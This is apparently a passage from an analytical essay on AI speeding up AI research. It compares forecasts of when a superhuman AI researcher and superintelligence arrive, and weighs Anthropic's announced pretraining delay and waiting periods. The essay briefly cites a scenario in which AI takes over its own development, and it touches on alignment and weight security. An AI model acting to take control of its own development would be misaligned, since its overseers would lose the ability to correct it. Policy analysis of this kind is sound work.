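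An experiment on organisation would avoid the difficulty of making researchers give up agents. A lab could randomly assign each team its older or newer model, and either separate agents for each researcher or one shared pool with a common record and strict checks. The figures below are invented and show the number of useful discoveries per team.

| | Separate agents | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 13 |
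| Newer model | 12 | 20 |

The newer model alone adds 20% and the shared pool alone adds 30%. If the two gains multiplied, the fourth group would make about 16 discoveries. A result of 20 would mean better organisation increases the gain from each new model, which is what people who stress organisation expect. A result of 13 would mean the newer model adds nothing to a well-organised team, perhaps because the team has run out of compute for experiments.

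Detecting this kind of interaction takes about four times as many teams as detecting an equally large effect of the model or the arrangement alone. Even a large lab may not have enough teams doing comparable work, so it would probably have to start with groups of agents on research tasks that a computer can score. It would then test whether the best arrangement also helped its human researchers.

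## What the competing views predict, and whether firms can choose the pace

Until a lab runs such an experiment, the best test of the three views is to turn them into forecasts and compare the forecasts with what happens. Several people published forecasts in November 2026, mostly in response to METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

### Superintelligence within a year

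Cotra inferred from that finding that AI might be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. She expects better models to speed them up more and more, so if they now do a year's work in a month, they will soon need even less time. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", or by about November 2027. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost everything.

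Cotra's forecast depends on the shape of the acceleration, which is hard to infer from so little data. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. One version of their forecast also assumes that the figure for May was 1.2. The table extrapolates from these two figures in three ways. The calculations in it are not theirs or Cotra's.

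| How the pace rises | May 2026 | Nov 2026 | May 2027 | Nov 2027 | Progress in the year to Nov 2027, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the same amount every six months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| By the same percentage every six months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| As a loop gain above one would raise it | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 10 | 3.7 |

In the last row, progress that used to take a year takes 10 months in May 2026, then 7.1, 4.1 and 1.2 months, falling by the same amount each time. The pace would become infinite in January 2028, so the trend would have to break before then.

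Even on this fastest path, the year to November 2027 brings less than four years' worth of progress at the old pace. AI could reach superintelligence in that time only if today's models are already less than four years away from it at that pace.

The fastest path also requires far more research labour. For overall progress to go ten times as fast while training compute grows as before, Cotra's formula implies that AI would have to make researchers roughly 200 to 360 times as productive, depending on how much of past progress came from compute. Her estimate for today's doubling is four to nine times, before she allows for ideas getting harder to find. An elasticity of substitution of 0.83, instead of the 1 she assumes, would raise the 360 to about 60,000. Better models might supply that much labour, but the forecast is much easier to believe if scarce experiment compute hardly limits research.

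### Why one group brought its forecast forward

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. They forecast two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. All of them now think the first will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

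In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median moved further, from about 2030 to 2027 by November, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by thezvi. Lifland attributed the change to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Under the group's August model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

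The group then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
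| Run the full model, keeping only the paths that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they look, because several use data from Anthropic, including the staff reports that METR treated as very weak evidence. At least three of the methods also leave out the speedup from automation itself, so the dates they predict may be too late.

The earliest date has another weakness. Lifland and colleagues simulated many possible futures and kept the rare ones in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. This is reasonable if the model is sound and events happened to be unusual. But an outcome that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against it, and they reached no firm conclusion about what was wrong with the model. When they also required the speed-up in May to be 1.2-fold, the forecast moved later.

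The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that at the end of 2025 the group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. The AI Futures Project's next update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Forecasters ought to respond to evidence, but given swings this large, a few months of new data could easily move the date again.

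thezvi, who was less surprised by METR's report, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Ege Erdil expects much slower progress. In his debate with Kokotajlo, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His doubt is about how long the loop would keep running, so he could accept that Anthropic has doubled its pace without expecting repeated doublings.

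If AI that outperforms human experts does not arrive before 2028, that would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose someone finds both forecasts equally credible, takes 50% as the AI Futures Project's chance of such AI arriving by then, and guesses that Erdil's would be 10%. The odds would shift to five to one in favour of the AI Futures Project if it arrives in time, but to only 1.8 to one in favour of Erdil if it does not.

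### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The three views also differ on things labs can measure along the way. The table shows the pace of progress relative to 2024 and 2025. The predictions in rows marked "inferred" are unpublished and follow from each argument. In rows marked "partly inferred", only some entries come from published forecasts.

| | Scaling and abstraction reinforce each other | Diminishing returns and bottlenecks win | Organisation decides |
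|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability growth (partly inferred) | 2027: over 3 times by December. 2028: 4 to 40 times | 2027: about 2 times at most. 2028: slowing | 2027: 3 times at some labs, 1.5 at others. 2028: slower labs catch up |
| Share of research led by AI (partly inferred) | 2027: nearly all by December. 2028: all | 2027: under half. 2028: about a 20% chance of nearly all | Both years: high only where labs can check results cheaply |
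| Extra algorithmic progress from doubling experiment compute (inferred) | Both years: about 40% | 2027: about 80%. 2028: nearly 100% | Both years: little where staff cannot keep up with results |
| Gap between labs with similar compute (inferred) | Follows model quality and widens | Small in both years | 2027: wide. 2028: narrower, as labs copy what works |

The range of 4 to 40 comes from Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin thinks AI could begin to do essentially all the work of developing its successors in the summer of 2027. Progress might then be 2 to 20 times as fast as today, and today's pace is already about double the old one, which gives 4 to 40 times the old pace. By Anthropic's own index, Claude already led 26% of the company's research in August after a steep rise, so the sceptics' prediction of "under half" could prove wrong early.

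In the compute row, a strong response to extra compute counts against rapid progress, because it would suggest that researchers are waiting for chips. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of 1, doubling experiment compute makes research about 40% faster however much labour a lab has. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling compute adds 33% with today's labour, 83% with ten times the labour (the table's assumption for 2027) and 98% with a hundred times (its assumption for 2028). If a lab saw the response to compute rise in this way as it added AI researchers, it would have good evidence of a bottleneck.

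Benchmark scores may not show in time which view is correct. If the old pace was 15 index points a year, the three paths in the first table imply gains of 15 to 17 points between November 2026 and May 2027, which are too close to tell apart. Over the whole year they imply 33, 37 and 55 points. If the fastest path is correct, clear evidence would come only when progress was already about ten times its old pace, so a company that wanted to slow down would have to decide before it had that evidence.

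### How Anthropic slowed itself down

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had started to slow its own AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws for the whole industry and describes steps that Anthropic has taken alone. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it also won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and that more than 100 staff will join the dozens already moved to safety and security work.

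The 14-day delay hardly changes the AI Futures Project's forecast. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept up the delay throughout the acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

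Six weeks without the next model sets research back by a few days, because researchers keep working with their existing models and lose only the extra help the next one would have given them. If the next model would make research 7% faster, the company does in 42 days without it what it would have done in about 39 days with it, so it falls behind by less than three days. This calculation is much simpler than Lifland's model, but it gives a similar answer.

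The company can also recover some of the lost time. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, warns that delaying training leaves an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better recipes that researchers found during the delay and can use as soon as training resumes. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run that starts six weeks late can use a recipe about 13% more efficient. The chips reserved for the run can also do other work, as OpenAI's did when it restricted its strongest model in August.

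A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Suppose six more generations follow, each making research 1.5 times as fast. Each 14-day wait then delays research by about five days, for a total of about 28. With 60-day waits, the total is 120 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126. Their explanation is the same: research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

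Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether. Six such waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a reactor's control rod. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

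A waiting period is less like a control rod, though, than like the delayed neutrons that slowed Fermi's pile. Control rods absorb neutrons, so each neutron leads to fewer new ones, whereas a waiting period postpones a model's contribution to research without making it smaller. A loop with a gain above one would still accelerate, but each cycle would take longer.

A cap on the compute a company may use for AI research would reduce research effort directly. Lifland prefers such caps, and according to Wiblin, the governor of California has recommended giving the state the power to impose them. Amodei would instead let regulators block models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

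Anthropic's decision to move staff also weakens the loop directly, but probably not by much. If researchers' pay is a third of research costs, moving 5% of researchers to safety work cuts the effort on capabilities by less than 2%.

Holding back a finished model from customers costs a company revenue, but it does not slow research if staff keep using the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists one case, OpenAI's decision in September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns.

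### Why delay anyway?

Anthropic said it delayed training to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, which means making it behave as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if safety work falls short by January. Judged by that purpose, the estimate of two to three days leaves out part of the benefit. If engineers spend the six weeks making the weights harder to steal, Anthropic gets six weeks of extra protection before the new model exists, even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous.

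Amodei also hopes to influence other companies. He argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers begin to expect it, and competitors follow. He says this "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead. This gives Anthropic a reason not to fall far behind. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

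Outsiders cannot check much of this. A critic in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as improving capabilities. In October, Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The critic believes the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway.

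annawang's proposal would make a waiting period easier to check. A company would send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The auditor would know when the wait began without having to see the weights.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of restraint on the same day as Amodei's essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which Kaplan considers easy to game. If one company waits, its competitors may carry on, and an agreement would help with this problem, which no company can solve alone. Lifland thinks even a slowdown by every American company would be too short, because making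 the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is far shorter than that.
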